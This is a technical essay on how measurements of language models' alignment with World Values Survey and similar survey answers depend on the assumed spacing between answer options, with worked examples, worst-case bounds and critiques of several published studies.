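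Like the standardised ratings that Haslett and colleagues used, each centred score depends on all of a model's answers. Two models can give identical answers about benevolence and still get different centred benevolence scores because they differ on tradition or power. The size of that difference, and sometimes its direction, depends on the distances between answer options in parts of the scale that neither model used for benevolence.

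The ranking of values within one model depends a little less on the interval assumption. Centring subtracts the same number from every value's score, so it can't change their order. If a model answers "very much like me" to both benevolence portraits and "like me" to both tradition portraits, benevolence ranks higher under any order-preserving recoding shared by all the portraits. If it gives benevolence a 1 and a 4 and tradition two 2s, the order depends on the distances assumed between response options. If each portrait can have its own scale, even the ranking in the first example is uncertain, because agreeing with a mildly worded portrait may express less commitment than agreeing with a strongly worded one.

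Asking a model to rank the values, or to choose the more important of two, would avoid assuming that answer options are equally spaced. A researcher could report that the model put benevolence above tradition in 80 of 100 runs, a count that doesn't depend on the distance between answers. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn note that models tend to favour options that come first, so the researcher would have to vary the order of the list. Rankings also don't show how strongly the model endorses the values, and averaging them would again assume equal spacing, this time between ranks.

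## Combining questions, and claims about size, spread and correlation

A benchmark's headline score usually averages over dozens or hundreds of questions. This requires assumptions not only about the gaps between answer options within each question, but also about how much a disagreement on one question counts compared with a disagreement on another.

### Putting questions on one scale

Santurkar and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both give every question's scale the same total length, so one step counts as 1/3 on a four-point item and 1/9 on a ten-point item. Moving from "rather important" to "very important" on religion therefore counts as much as moving from 4 to 7 on whether divorce is justifiable. These may be equally large changes of opinion, but the survey gives no evidence either way.

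Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, rescale ordered questions in the same way and count any mismatch on an unordered question as 1. In their average, such a mismatch counts as much as answering "very important" for someone who said "not at all important".

Other conventions weight the questions differently. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) report one of their error measures in raw scale points. Eleven of their sixteen World Values Survey questions have ten options, so an answer can be off by as much as 9 points. On their three-option questions the maximum is 2, so the ten-option questions dominate the average. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) divide by the variance of the human answers, so a given difference counts for more on questions where people mostly agree.

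Whether distances are measured in steps or with every scale set to length 1 can decide which population is nearer to a model. Suppose that, with equal gaps between answers, population A is nearer by 0.10 of the scale on a four-point item, and population B is nearer by 0.06 of the scale on a ten-point item. With both scales set to length 1, A is nearer on average. Measured in steps, A is nearer by 0.30 on the first item and B by 0.54 on the second, so B is nearer on average.

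### The worst case over many questions

Setting every scale to length 1 does make it possible to work out how much damage unequal gaps can do to an average. Take the claim that model M is nearer to A than to B by Wasserstein distance. At each cut point *k* of question *q*, subtract A's distance from the model from B's:

$$\Delta_q(k)=\bigl|F_M(k)-F_B(k)\bigr|-\bigl|F_M(k)-F_A(k)\bigr|$$

These are the values that had to be at least zero in the single-question test. The worst choice of gaps for A brings its lead on the question arbitrarily close to the smallest of these values.

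If each of the *Q* questions may have its own recoding, the gaps can be as unfavourable as possible on all of them at once. The lowest value that A's average lead can approach is therefore

$$L=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\min_k \Delta_q(k)$$

If *L* is positive, no set of recodings can make B nearer on average. If it is negative, some set can. Here is a case with two questions:

| | First cut point | Second | Third | A's lead with equal gaps | Worst case |
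|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Question 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Average | | | | 0.15 | 0.025 |

Question 1 is the invented example that failed the single-question test. With equal weights, A's lead in the average can't reverse, because A leads by at least 0.20 on question 2, which is more than A can trail by on question 1. If question 1 had more than 4/3 the weight of question 2, A could fall behind.

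Letting every question have its own gaps is sometimes too pessimistic. Questions with the same answer labels may well share the same gaps. If they do, the worst case comes from averaging the values across questions at each cut point and then taking the smallest average. If question 2 had the values 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, separate recodings would still give a worst case of 0.025. A shared recoding would give 0.075, because the gap least favorable to A on question 1 is the most favorable to A on question 2.

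The worst-case lead can't exceed the lead with equal gaps, so published scores already show which claims are at risk. In the study by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.002 higher against the United States than against Chile. That lead could hold in the worst case only if it were spread almost perfectly evenly over the cut points of nearly every question. The United States led Egypt by 0.111, so that claim could pass, but the size of the lead doesn't prove that it would.

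Failing the test is weak evidence that a claim is false. With 144 questions, the worst case requires the most harmful spacing on every question, which nobody has reason to expect. Claims also fail more easily on long scales, since a ten-point item has nine cut points at which A might happen to do badly. Passing shows that the claim holds however the answers are spaced.

The same calculation works for any claim that adds and subtracts Wasserstein distances. Luo and colleagues' result that the gap between richer and poorer countries shrank uses four kinds of distance, because it compares the model with each group of countries before and after training. If the model is closer to the richer countries both times, one can combine the four distances at each cut point and again take the smallest value for each question.

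### Percentage improvements

Even when a model has clearly improved, the size of the improvement can depend on the gaps assumed between adjacent answers. Suppose a model's cumulative shares differ from a country's by 0.40, 0.20 and 0.20 at the three cut points before training, and by 0.20, 0.18 and 0.18 afterwards. The model has moved closer at every cut point, so training helped under every recoding. With equal gaps, the distance falls from 0.267 to 0.187, an improvement of 30%. With gaps of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the improvement is 40%. In general, the percentage can lie anywhere between the smallest and largest improvements at a single cut point, here 10% and 50%. Economists who study life satisfaction have had the same problem with ratios.

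The 16.8% improvement that Czolgowski and Iyasele report comes from a single ten-point question about how important God is in the respondent's life. It is the average for the five personas on which the Polish model had done worst, all of them American, and all five improved. They trained the model on other survey questions, excluding religious ones, so it couldn't memorize the answers.

The model's narrow answers make the percentage sensitive to the gaps. When the model played an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium education, 90% of its answers were 5, while 37% of the real respondents in that group chose 10. Suppose that training moved a model from always answering 5 to always answering 6. Only the cut point between 5 and 6 would be affected, and the distance would fall by

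$$g_5\,\bigl[1-2F(5)\bigr]$$

where *F*(5) is the share of people who chose 5 or lower. The whole improvement would be proportional to one of the nine gaps. If that gap were half as long as equal spacing assumes, the improvement in points would be half as large.

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) found that training on survey answers reduced the Wasserstein distance consistently across subpopulations and survey waves, including waves on topics missing from the training data. This is good evidence that the improvement isn't limited to one group or topic, but it doesn't show whether the size of the improvement depends on the spacing assumed between answer options. Testing that would require recomputing the distances with other spacings.

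### Correlations between countries

Many studies test whether a model's figures rise and fall with those of real countries. Like Libovický's self-correlation distance, a Pearson correlation between country averages depends on the gaps between the answer codes. Ranking the countries and using a Spearman correlation doesn't remove this dependence if the researcher has already averaged the codes, because changing the gaps can change the order of the averages.

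Take a question with three answers and three invented countries:

| Country | Low | Middle | High | Average, equal gaps | Average, gaps 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Q | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| R | 5% | 25% | 70% | 0.825 | 0.875 |

Suppose a model's own figures for the three countries are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.825. With equal gaps, both correlations are 1. With the second set of gaps, P's average becomes higher than Q's, the Pearson correlation falls to 0.91 and the Spearman correlation falls to 0.50, so here the change affects the rank-based measure more. Having only three countries makes this an extreme case, but the order of two averages is certain to hold for any set of gaps only when one country's answers dominate the other's.

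Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, used a Spearman correlation in this way. They averaged each country's answers to 33 WVS questions, added its two coordinates on the Inglehart-Welzel map, and standardised all 35 figures across countries. They then calculated the distance between each pair of countries on these figures and compared it with the distance between the same two countries in the internal activity of three language models. Across the 903 pairs of 43 countries, the correlations were 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.28 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.52 for Qwen-3.5-27B.

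The answer codes are used in the first step, so ranking the distances afterwards doesn't remove their influence. Still, moderately uneven gaps between answers probably wouldn't eliminate the relationship. It is based on 35 figures per country, and correlations of 0.25, 0.23 and 0.44 remained after Arif and colleagues removed the effect of geography. But the difference of 0.06 between Llama and Gemma is weak evidence for ranking one above the other, because reading Gemma's activity at a different layer of the network raises its correlation from 0.28 to 0.53.

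Researchers don't need to assign numbers to survey answers if they compare the shares of people on each side of a question. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked models to imagine surveying people on a topic and report the replies, which another model labelled as for or against. They then calculated the Spearman correlation, across topics, between the share of replies in favour and the share of real respondents on the favourable side of the scale's midpoint. The correlation was about 0.4 for the best models. This method doesn't depend on the gaps between answers. A Pearson correlation wouldn't have depended on them either, because percentages are evenly spaced.

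The ranking can still depend on the choice of cut point. In the counts above, 57% of American respondents call religion "very" or "rather" important, and 33% call it "very important". If 50% called something else "very" or "rather" important and 45% called it "very important", religion would rank higher at the middle cut point and lower at the first one.

### Whether models are less diverse than people

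Researchers often find that language models give less varied answers than people. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) sums up earlier work in which synthetic samples matched human averages but had too little variance, including on WVS questions. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it depends on the gaps. In the following invented case, the verdict reverses:

| | Very important | Rather important | Not very important | Not at all important | Variance, equal gaps | Variance, gaps 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
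|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.028 | 0.090 |
| People | 5% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 0.072 | 0.050 |

If the gaps between adjacent answer options are equal, people's answers are more than twice as varied as the model's. If the first gap takes up more than about 48% of the scale and the other two are equal, the model's answers are more varied, because they fall on both sides of the largest gap.

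It's easier to see what order alone can establish by using the average distance between two randomly chosen answers:

$$2\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} g_k\,F(k)\bigl[1-F(k)\bigr]$$

The product *F*(*k*)[1 − *F*(*k*)] is largest when a cut point splits the answers in half, and zero when all the answers are on the same side. By this measure, people are more varied than a model under every recoding exactly when the product for people is at least as large as the product for the model at every cut point. In the example, the product for people is larger at the second and third cut points but smaller at the first, where it is 0.05 for people and 0.25 for the model.

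Entropy uses only the share of answers in each category, so it doesn't depend on the gaps between categories. It is 1.65 bits for people and 1 bit for the model, so people's answers are more varied. But entropy ignores order, so a model that split its answers evenly between "very important" and "not at all important" would also score 1 bit. Averaging the products over the cut points takes order into account and gives each cut point the same weight. The result is 0.139 for people and 0.083 for the model. This average is half the equal-gap measure, so it is free of assumptions about distance only if the researcher reads it as counting category boundaries.

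Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of models' answers both with and without numeric codes. They had six small open models answer 31 WVS questions as personas from 14 countries, before and after training on survey answers. Their diversity score is the average rescaled distance between answers from personas of different countries. They also counted how many different options appeared, which needs no numeric codes.

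| | Diversity score | Number of different options chosen |
|---|---|---|
| People | 37.9 | 3.61 |
| Models before training | 17.5 to 31.2 | 2.06 to 2.66 |
| Models after training | 0.5 to 10.6 | 1.06 to 1.71 |

The count that doesn't use numeric codes makes the loss of diversity hard to dispute. A model that always gives the same answer has no spread under any recoding, and the trained models come close to doing so. The exact scores are weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues take a score below 11 to imply that more than 90% of answers would be identical, which doesn't follow. On a four-option question, one step counts as 33.3, so a score of 10 could mean that 30% of pairs differ by one step and the other 70% are identical.

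On trust in people of another nationality, nearly all the trained models always answered "do not trust very much", though 53.8% of people chose "trust somewhat". Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models default to a cautious option close to many people's answers. This explanation also fails, because an option that more than half of people choose is the median, so "trust somewhat" is closer to people's answers on average under every recoding.

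A model's answers can also be more concentrated than people's and still have a larger variance. In Suchecki and Florès's study of European survey questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its most common answer on whether most people can be trusted 43% of the time, while people gave theirs 19% of the time. The model's answers had the larger variance because they fell on a few options that were far apart. Whether that makes them more or less diverse depends on what the reader wants to know, and the distance between options again depends on the numeric codes assigned to them.

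### Do models exaggerate the effect of demographics?

Chen and colleagues tested a claim about spread both with and without codes. When a model answers as, say, a conservative woman from the South, those traits might determine its answers more than they determine real people's opinions. They call this over-determination, or stereotyping.

Their human data came from 10 questions in the General Social Survey (GSS), with answers from 14,704 Americans from 2016 to 2024, and 16 questions in Wave 7 of the WVS, with answers from 91,774 people in 63 countries. For each question, they described about 100 of these people to Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. The American profiles included age, sex, race, education, region and politics. They ran each model twice with a prompt asking for one answer and twice with a prompt asking for the probability of every answer.

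The first measure is η² (eta-squared), the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups:

$$\eta^2=\frac{\text{variation between groups}}{\text{total variation}}$$

The measure is 0 if the group averages are equal, and 1 if the groups differ but everyone within each group gives the same answer. Because it uses averages and squared distances, it depends on the gaps between the numbers assigned to the answers on any question with more than two options. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated it only for ordered questions, and the GSS part has just three of these.

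The second measure is Cramér's *V*, which treats the answers as unordered labels. It starts from a table of groups by answers and compares the count in each cell with the count expected if group and answer were unrelated. These differences add up to the statistic χ² (chi-squared), and

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,\min(r-1,\,c-1)}}$$

where *n* is the number of answers, *r* the number of groups and *c* the number of answer options. It also runs from 0 to 1, and renumbering the options can't change it.

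The table gives the median amount by which the model's value exceeds the human value for the single-answer prompt, where the paper reports both measures. The number in brackets is how many combinations of question and grouping had a 95% interval that excluded zero.

| Survey and model | Excess η² | Excess *V* |
|---|---|---|
| GSS, Haiku 4.5 | 0.048 (5 of 8) | 0.108 |
| GSS, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.081 (10 of 12) | 0.152 (22 of 40) |
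| WVS, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.107 (31 of 32) | 0.160 (23 of 32) |
| WVS, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.136 (31 of 32) | 0.166 |

Some individual results are far larger. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, and 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%. More capable models did no better, and Sonnet exaggerated more than Haiku.

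The two measures agree, so numbering the answers didn't create the pattern, but this agreement doesn't confirm the effect sizes. The paper describes the result on banks as roughly a forty-fold exaggeration. That figure is a ratio of two η² values, and different gaps between the numbered answers would change both. Because the human value is only 1.5%, even a slight change in it would alter the ratio a lot.

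A higher *V* does not guarantee a higher η² under every recoding. With only two groups, *V*² is the highest η² that any numbering of the answers could produce. A model can have a higher maximum than people and still have a lower η² under a particular recoding, if its groups differ mainly at a step between adjacent answers that the recoding makes short.

Sample size is a bigger worry than coding. Both measures come out too high in small samples because groups differ by chance. Even if politics were unrelated to the answers, 100 people in seven political groups would produce an η² of about 0.06 on average and, with three answer options, a *V* of about 0.24. Chen and colleagues calculated the human figures from the full surveys, where this bias almost disappears, and the model figures from about 100 people per question. They report no correction for the bias, and their bootstrap intervals don't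 remove it because they come from resampling the same people. In the WVS sample, about 91 people per question are spread over as many as 63 countries, so the bias could be much larger there.

The median excesses in the table are therefore hard to interpret, and agreement between two measures with the same bias is weaker evidence than it looks. Calculating the human values from the same hundred or so people whom the models imitated would fix this.

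Chance can't explain the largest differences. One question was whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people. Among real respondents, the share answering on the high side of the scale differed by less than 5 percentage points between education levels. In Sonnet's answers, it differed by 74 points, with a 95% interval from 60 to 86. This comparison requires only a cut point on the scale, so it doesn't assume that the answers are equally spaced.

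The study also found that the models predicted individuals' answers poorly, again with and without codes. On the WVS, they matched a person's exact answer 17% to 25% of the time with the single-answer prompt, while looking up the most common answer among people with similar demographics was right 39% of the time. On the GSS, the best model only tied with the lookup, at 59%. Measures that give credit for near misses led to the same conclusion.

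Suchecki and Florès ran a second test, which is stronger where the first is weak. They built 14,000 personas from real respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona had 31 attributes, including 21 answers about personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 questions as each persona. The researchers then used the attributes to predict both the real and the synthetic answers, always testing on people left out of the fit.

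The attributes explained 19% of the variation in people's answers, 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. Both models were more predictable than people on every question, with the lowest figure for a model (41%) above the highest for people (27%). Small-sample bias can't be the cause, because the human and model figures both came from the same sample of thousands of people. The study relies on coded answers throughout, but the gaps between answer options would have to be very uneven on many questions to eliminate differences of that size.

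The paper's claim that personas matter 3.2 times as much for Gemini as for people, and 2.4 times as much for GPT-5-mini, is much less secure. Those ratios measure explained variation in units of human variance. When explained variation is measured as a share of each source's own variance, the ratios become 3.6 for Gemini and 3.8 for GPT-5-mini, so the order of the two models reverses even with the same spacing between answer options.

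## How unequal the steps between answers are for people

The tests so far allow gaps of any size between adjacent answers, even one that spans nearly the whole scale. It's hard to believe people use survey scales like that. A claim that fails such a test may still be sound if only a bizarre spacing would reverse it, so it matters how uneven the gaps really are.

### A measure of unevenness

Kaiser and Lepinteur measure how uneven a set of gaps is by its non-linearity cost, *C*. This is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by the largest standard deviation possible with *K* answers:

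$$C=\frac{SD(g_1,\dots,g_{K-1})}{\sqrt{K-2}\,/\,(K-1)}$$

*C* is 0 when all gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale. Gaps with a *C* of 0.1 are as uneven as if 10% of the scale's length went to one gap and the other 90% were split equally among all the gaps, including that one.

If four answers have gaps of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the standard deviation of the gaps is 0.118. Dividing that by the largest possible standard deviation, √2/3 or 0.471, gives a *C* of 0.25. *C* would be the same if the long gap came last. Kaiser and Lepinteur wanted a measure that does not depend on the order of the gaps because they had no evidence about which gaps people make longest.

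### The slider experiment and three checks

To find realistic values of *C*, Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 people in the United States and the United Kingdom in April 2026. Each person rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, then saw a line with a slider for each of the eleven answers. They moved the sliders until the distances matched how they had understood the scale. The two end sliders were fixed, and the others started at random positions, which would give a *C* of about 0.3 if nobody moved them.

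The preferred estimate is 0.174, with a 95% interval from 0.161 to 0.187. It covers the 883 people who passed an attention check and a comprehension check, and it corrects for people who left sliders near their starting points. Anyone whose *C* was below 0.1 had to say whether they had meant the spacing to be equal, and those who said yes, about 36% of the sample, were given a *C* of 0. Roughly another third had a *C* below 0.2, and very few were above 0.5. Age, education and similar characteristics explained little of the variation between people.

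Moving sliders is an odd task, so the researchers compared the result with three other methods. In the first, they told a random subset of people to treat the satisfaction scale as evenly spaced, then worked out what gaps would make the other people's answers match that group's. In the second, survey respondents stated the size of each gap directly. In the third, people rated their own height and weight from 0 to 10 and gave the actual figures. If people who answer 7 are on average 4 cm taller than those who answer 6, the gap between 6 and 7 is 4 cm.

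| Method | People | *C* |
|---|---|---|
| Sliders, preferred estimate | 883 | 0.174 |
| Instruction to space evenly | 584 | 0.119 |
| Stated size of each gap | 508 | 0.124 |
| Height, two surveys | 976 and 1,147 | 0.140 and 0.137 |
| Weight, two surveys | 976 and 1,147 | 0.235 and 0.171 |

Every interval for *C* excludes zero, and Kaiser and Lepinteur conclude from this that people don't space the answers equally. The evidence is weaker than it seems because *C* can't be negative, so a slightly misplaced slider or a small sample raises it even if everyone has equal steps in mind. The true figures may well be lower.

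The slider and stated-gap figures also average each person's unevenness, while the other methods produce one set of gaps for a whole group. If one person's gaps are wider at the bottom of the scale and another's are wider at the top, both have a positive *C*, but their average gaps could be equal. A benchmark applies the same gaps to everyone, so the group figures are more relevant to it.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect fairly equal steps. Plant (2020), in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, argues that people answering a survey want to be understood but can't agree beforehand on what a 7 means, so they look for the interpretation that others are most likely to choose. Similarly, two strangers who have to meet in New York without speaking might both go to Grand Central Station at noon. Plant thinks equal steps are the obvious choice because people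 know them from height, weight and income. This is plausible for a scale of numbers, but it's less clear what the obvious interpretation of a label like "rather important" would be.

### How often realistic gaps change a published result

Kaiser and Lepinteur also re-ran the regressions in more than 80 economics papers, producing over 40,000 estimates. About 60% of the well-being results can be reversed if the steps between answers can be any size. That share fell to 25% when they allowed only steps about as unequal as those in their slider results, with a *C* of up to roughly 0.20.

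Weak results were the most likely to reverse. Almost none of the estimates that the papers discussed and that were statistically significant at the 5% level reversed at a realistic *C*. In the five leading journals, some spacing of the answers could reverse 41% of the estimates on well-being, and larger shares of those on political preferences (44%), risk (56%) and trust (58%).

The estimated sizes of effects are much less stable than their signs. Using answers from 1.2 million Americans, Kaiser and Lepinteur estimated how much extra income would make up for being unemployed. For someone on the median income, the estimate is about $226,000 a year if the gaps between answers are equal, and ranges from $186,000 to $312,000 if *C* can be as high as 0.20.

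Percentage improvements in alignment also depend on the assumed gaps between answers. In the invented training example above, the model's distance from a country fell by 30% with equal gaps, but the drop could be anywhere from 10% to 50% if the gaps can take any values. Limiting *C* to 0.20 narrows the range to 23–35%.

### What it costs to reverse the earlier examples

The formula that Kaiser and Lepinteur derived for regression coefficients also works for closeness claims, since both are sums of differences at the cut points, weighted by the gaps. Let Δ(*k*) be population A's lead over population B at cut point *k*, as in the previous section. If the average of these leads is positive and *V* is their variance, the smallest *C* that produces a tie is

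$$C^*=\frac{\bar\Delta}{\sqrt{(K-2)\,V}}$$

This holds as long as it doesn't require a negative gap, and it doesn't in any of the cases below.

In the example with three distributions, A's leads were −0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. Their average is 0.05 and their variance is 0.02, so *C*\* is 0.05/√0.04, or 0.25. In the example with one answer each, where the model chose 2, A chose 1 and B chose 4, the leads in steps are −1, 1 and 1, and *C*\* is again 0.25. Both comparisons reverse once the first gap takes up more than half the scale, and the steps are least unequal at that point when the other two gaps split the rest evenly.

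| Claim | Smallest *C* that produces a tie |
|---|---|
| Model that always answers "rather important" is nearer to the US than to Germany, by Wasserstein distance | 0.08 |
| One answer each: model is nearer to A | 0.25 |
| Three distributions: model is nearer to A | 0.25 |
| Average American happiness fell from 1973 to 2006 | 0.36 |
| Model that always answers "rather important" is nearer to the US than to Germany, by averages | 0.39 |
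| Switching from "very" to "not very important" brings a model nearer to the US average | 0.58 |

A is more likely to be ahead in both examples at 0.25. A tie would require more unevenness than the average person showed in the slider task, though not far more, since roughly 30% of people had a *C* of 0.2 or higher. The unevenness would also have to be of the right kind, because only one spacing with a *C* of exactly 0.25 produces a tie in these examples, and all the others leave A ahead.

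The Wasserstein comparison between the United States and Germany is much less robust. It reverses at a *C* of 0.08, which is below every estimate in the table of methods. If every pattern of long and short gaps were equally likely, about 35% of spacings with a *C* of 0.174 would put the model nearer to Germany.

A benchmark with many questions can use the same reasoning. If *C* can't exceed some limit *c* on any question, A's lead on a question can't fall below

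$$\bar\Delta-c\sqrt{(K-2)\,V}$$

Averaging this over the questions gives a less pessimistic worst case than allowing gaps of any size. For the two invented questions in the previous section, A's average lead was 0.15 with equal gaps and could fall to 0.025 with gaps of any size. With *C* limited to 0.20, it can't fall below 0.124.

### From eleven numbers to four labels

All of this relies on a figure from one question about life satisfaction, which people in two rich English-speaking countries answered online on an eleven-point scale. The World Values Survey asks about religion, divorce and political leaders in dozens of languages, often with four worded answers. Kaiser and Lepinteur say that their tests cover only one type of well-being scale and can't show which gaps between answers are longer.

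*C* also depends on the number of answers. On an eleven-point scale, a *C* of 0.174 means that the standard deviation of the gaps is about 52% of the average gap. Gaps that are just as uneven in proportion give a *C* of 0.37 on a four-point item, which is enough to undo both examples at 0.25. But each step on a four-point item may cover several steps of the longer scale, in which case some of the unevenness would cancel out. If the smaller gaps vary independently, *C* is about 0.20. The slider data can't show whether 0.37 or 0.20 is more accurate.

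### Distances between worded answers

Older studies measured the labels themselves. In 1995, researchers had 117 Americans and 221 Germans rate how much agreement various phrases express, from 0 for total disagreement to 20 for total agreement. Mohler, Smith and Harkness (1998), in *Respondents' ratings of expressions from response scales*, report these medians for the standard five-point scale:

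| Label | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 19 | 20 |
| Agree | 16.5 | 18 |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Disagree | 3.5 | 3 |
| Strongly disagree | 1 | 1 |
| *C* of the five-point scale | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| *C* without the middle answer | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The medians are safer to use here than the averages, because two sources give different averages for the German "agree" in the same study. Mohler and colleagues report 19.05, while Smith (2004), in *Methods for Assessing and Calibrating Response Scales Across Countries and Languages*, reports 17.4 to 17.5.

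In both languages, "agree" is close to "strongly agree" and far from "disagree". Dropping the middle answer leaves the four options that the World Values Survey uses for its question on men as political leaders. If people kept the same distances in mind, the step from "agree" to "disagree" would take up 72% of the American scale and 79% of the German one, more than twice the third that equal spacing gives it.

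Labels of importance are somewhat more even. Smith reports average American ratings of 18.2 for "very important", 13.4 for "fairly important", 4.7 for "not very important" and 1.4 for "not at all important". As shares of the range from top to bottom, the gaps are 0.29, 0.52 and 0.20, and *C* is 0.29. The study didn't include "rather important", the label on the religion question, so "fairly important" stands in for it here. Using "somewhat important" instead gives a *C* of 0.22, and "pretty important" gives 0.42. The middle gap is the largest with any of the three.

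These gaps are far more uneven than the 0.08 that could reverse the comparison between the United States and Germany, but they don't reverse it. With the "fairly important" gaps, the margin by which the model is closer to the United States than to Germany grows from 0.017 to 0.052, because the extra length is at a cut point where Americans are nearer to the model. The conclusions in the two examples at 0.25 also hold, because the first gap is much less than half the scale. A low *C*\* is a reason to look for evidence about the particular gaps, and here that evidence supports the original claim.

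However, the ratings probably exaggerate how uneven the gaps are in a real survey, because people rated the phrases one by one, mostly in shuffled order. Smith suggests that people may space the same phrases more equally when they see them laid out as a scale. Part of the study supports this idea. When seven phrases from "strongly against" to "strongly in favor of" came in that order, 72% of people rated them in a consistent order, but only 37% did so when the phrases were mixed up. This shows that the layout affects people's ratings, but not that it makes the steps equal.

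Smith also used the measured distances to recode real answers to 34 agree/disagree questions about religion and the environment. The correlations between answers barely changed, and most of the changes made them slightly weaker. This is reassuring for studies that correlate answers, but less so for claims about which country a model is closest to, because a small change can decide which country ranks first.

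The ten-point questions on divorce and similar acts have labels only at the ends, which may produce the opposite pattern. *Translation Symmetry and Familiarity of End-Point Anchor Points in Likert Scales* (Šulc, Erčulj and Mihelič, 2025) cites a study of five-point scales by Björn Lantz, in which people saw the middle steps as longer when every answer had a label and the outer steps as longer when only the ends did. If the same happens with ten points, "never justifiable" is further from 2 than 5 is from 6. A single recoding for a whole benchmark would then be wrong for one type of question or the other.

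There is little evidence from other languages. In 2001, researchers repeated the rating task with 405 people in Japan. According to Smith, 12 of 26 importance phrases differed by at least a point between English and Japanese, compared with 4 of 25 between English and German. The strongest Japanese phrases for agreement and disagreement were also less extreme than the English ones. *Designing Rating Scales for Equidistance* (Tschauko, Breitsohl and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer project to measure labels in the United States and German-speaking countries, but this would still leave out most of the languages in the World Values Survey.

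Distances between labels may not fully explain which answers people choose, either. Šulc and colleagues gave 532 Slovenian smartphone users the same questions with different end labels. People chose the natural phrase for "completely agree" more often than a stilted literal translation of "strongly agree", even though Americans in Smith's study had rated "completely agree" as more extreme. A model's answers could differ from a country's partly because the translators picked an awkward phrase, and adjusting the assumed distances between answers would not correct for that.

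## Whether people and models use the answer scale alike

The tests so far apply the same gaps between answers to everybody. In the counts above, 33% of Americans and 14% of Germans call religion "very important". Reading this as a difference in religiosity assumes that people in both countries use the phrase for the same strength of feeling. Comparing either country with a model assumes that the model uses the phrase as people in that country do.

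### From an opinion to an answer

*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) summarizes a well-known account by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues of how people answer survey questions. In this account, people understand the question, recall relevant information, form a judgement and then match it to one of the available answers. Survey researchers often represent the last step as Liddell and Kruschke do, with thresholds that divide a continuous range of opinion into intervals, one for each answer.

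In this picture, each answer covers a range of the line, so people who give the same answer can hold different opinions. People can also hold the same opinion but give different answers if their thresholds differ. Recoding assigns one number to each answer, so it can't represent either case.

### Differences hidden inside an answer

Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang dispute the dominance rule's assumption that each answer stands for the same average feeling in both groups. Bond told Purdue University (2019) that "not everyone who says they're pretty happy feels the same". Bond and Lang argue in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) that surveys with a few possible answers therefore can't rank two groups by average happiness without strong assumptions.

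With three answers and no assumption about the shape of the distribution, group A is certain to be happier on average than group B only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and A's share of highest answers is at least as large as B's share of middle ones. Otherwise A's middle answers could all come from the bottom of the range of happiness that answer covers, and B's from the top. In an online appendix with the same title, Bond and Lang (2018) reviewed nine topics in happiness research and found no comparison that met these conditions.

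One of their cases is Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered families in poor neighbourhoods vouchers for housing in low-poverty areas. The table compares families who moved with such a voucher to similar families in the control group.

| | Control group | Voucher group |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 24.2% | 26.2% |
| Pretty happy | 47.0% | 56.4% |
| Not too happy | 28.8% | 17.4% |

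The voucher group's answers dominate the control group's, so no recoding that preserves the order of the three answers can put the control group ahead. Bond and Lang put it ahead by changing the assumed distribution of happiness within each category.

They make the usual assumption that happiness follows a bell curve in each group, with thresholds at 0 and 1. The shares in the table then imply an average of 0.444 and a standard deviation of 0.794 for the control group, against 0.596 and 0.635 for the voucher group. (The appendix labels the standard deviations as variances.) The control group is less happy on average, but its happiness varies more, so the fitted curves put a larger share of it above 1.20, well inside the "very happy" range.

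Next they replace each person's happiness *h* with $e^{ch}$, where *c* is a positive number. This stretches the upper end of the line but leaves everyone in the same order, so it fits the survey answers just as well. If *h* has average μ and standard deviation σ, the new average is

$$\exp\!\left(c\mu+\tfrac12c^2\sigma^2\right)$$

Because this grows with the spread, the more divided control group catches up as *c* increases. The two averages are equal at

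$$c=\frac{2(\mu_{\text{voucher}}-\mu_{\text{control}})}{\sigma_{\text{control}}^2-\sigma_{\text{voucher}}^2}\approx1.33$$

and the control group is happier at any larger value. The stretched distribution is called log-normal. If the more divided group had started ahead, stretching the lower end instead would have reversed the order. A ranking based on bell curves is therefore safe only if both groups have exactly the same spread, and Bond and Lang rejected equal spreads in every case where they could test for them.

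How much this matters depends on how believable the stretching is. At a *c* of 1.33, each unit of the original line represents nearly four times as much happiness as the one below it. Bond and Lang note that the resulting distribution is still less skewed than American incomes, and they see no good reason to prefer a bell curve. Kaiser and Vendrik reply that the surveys contain no information about how happiness varies within an answer, so a reversal that relies on such variation is highly speculative. These positions are compatible, because the data don't prove that the voucher group is happier but also give no reason to think it isn't.

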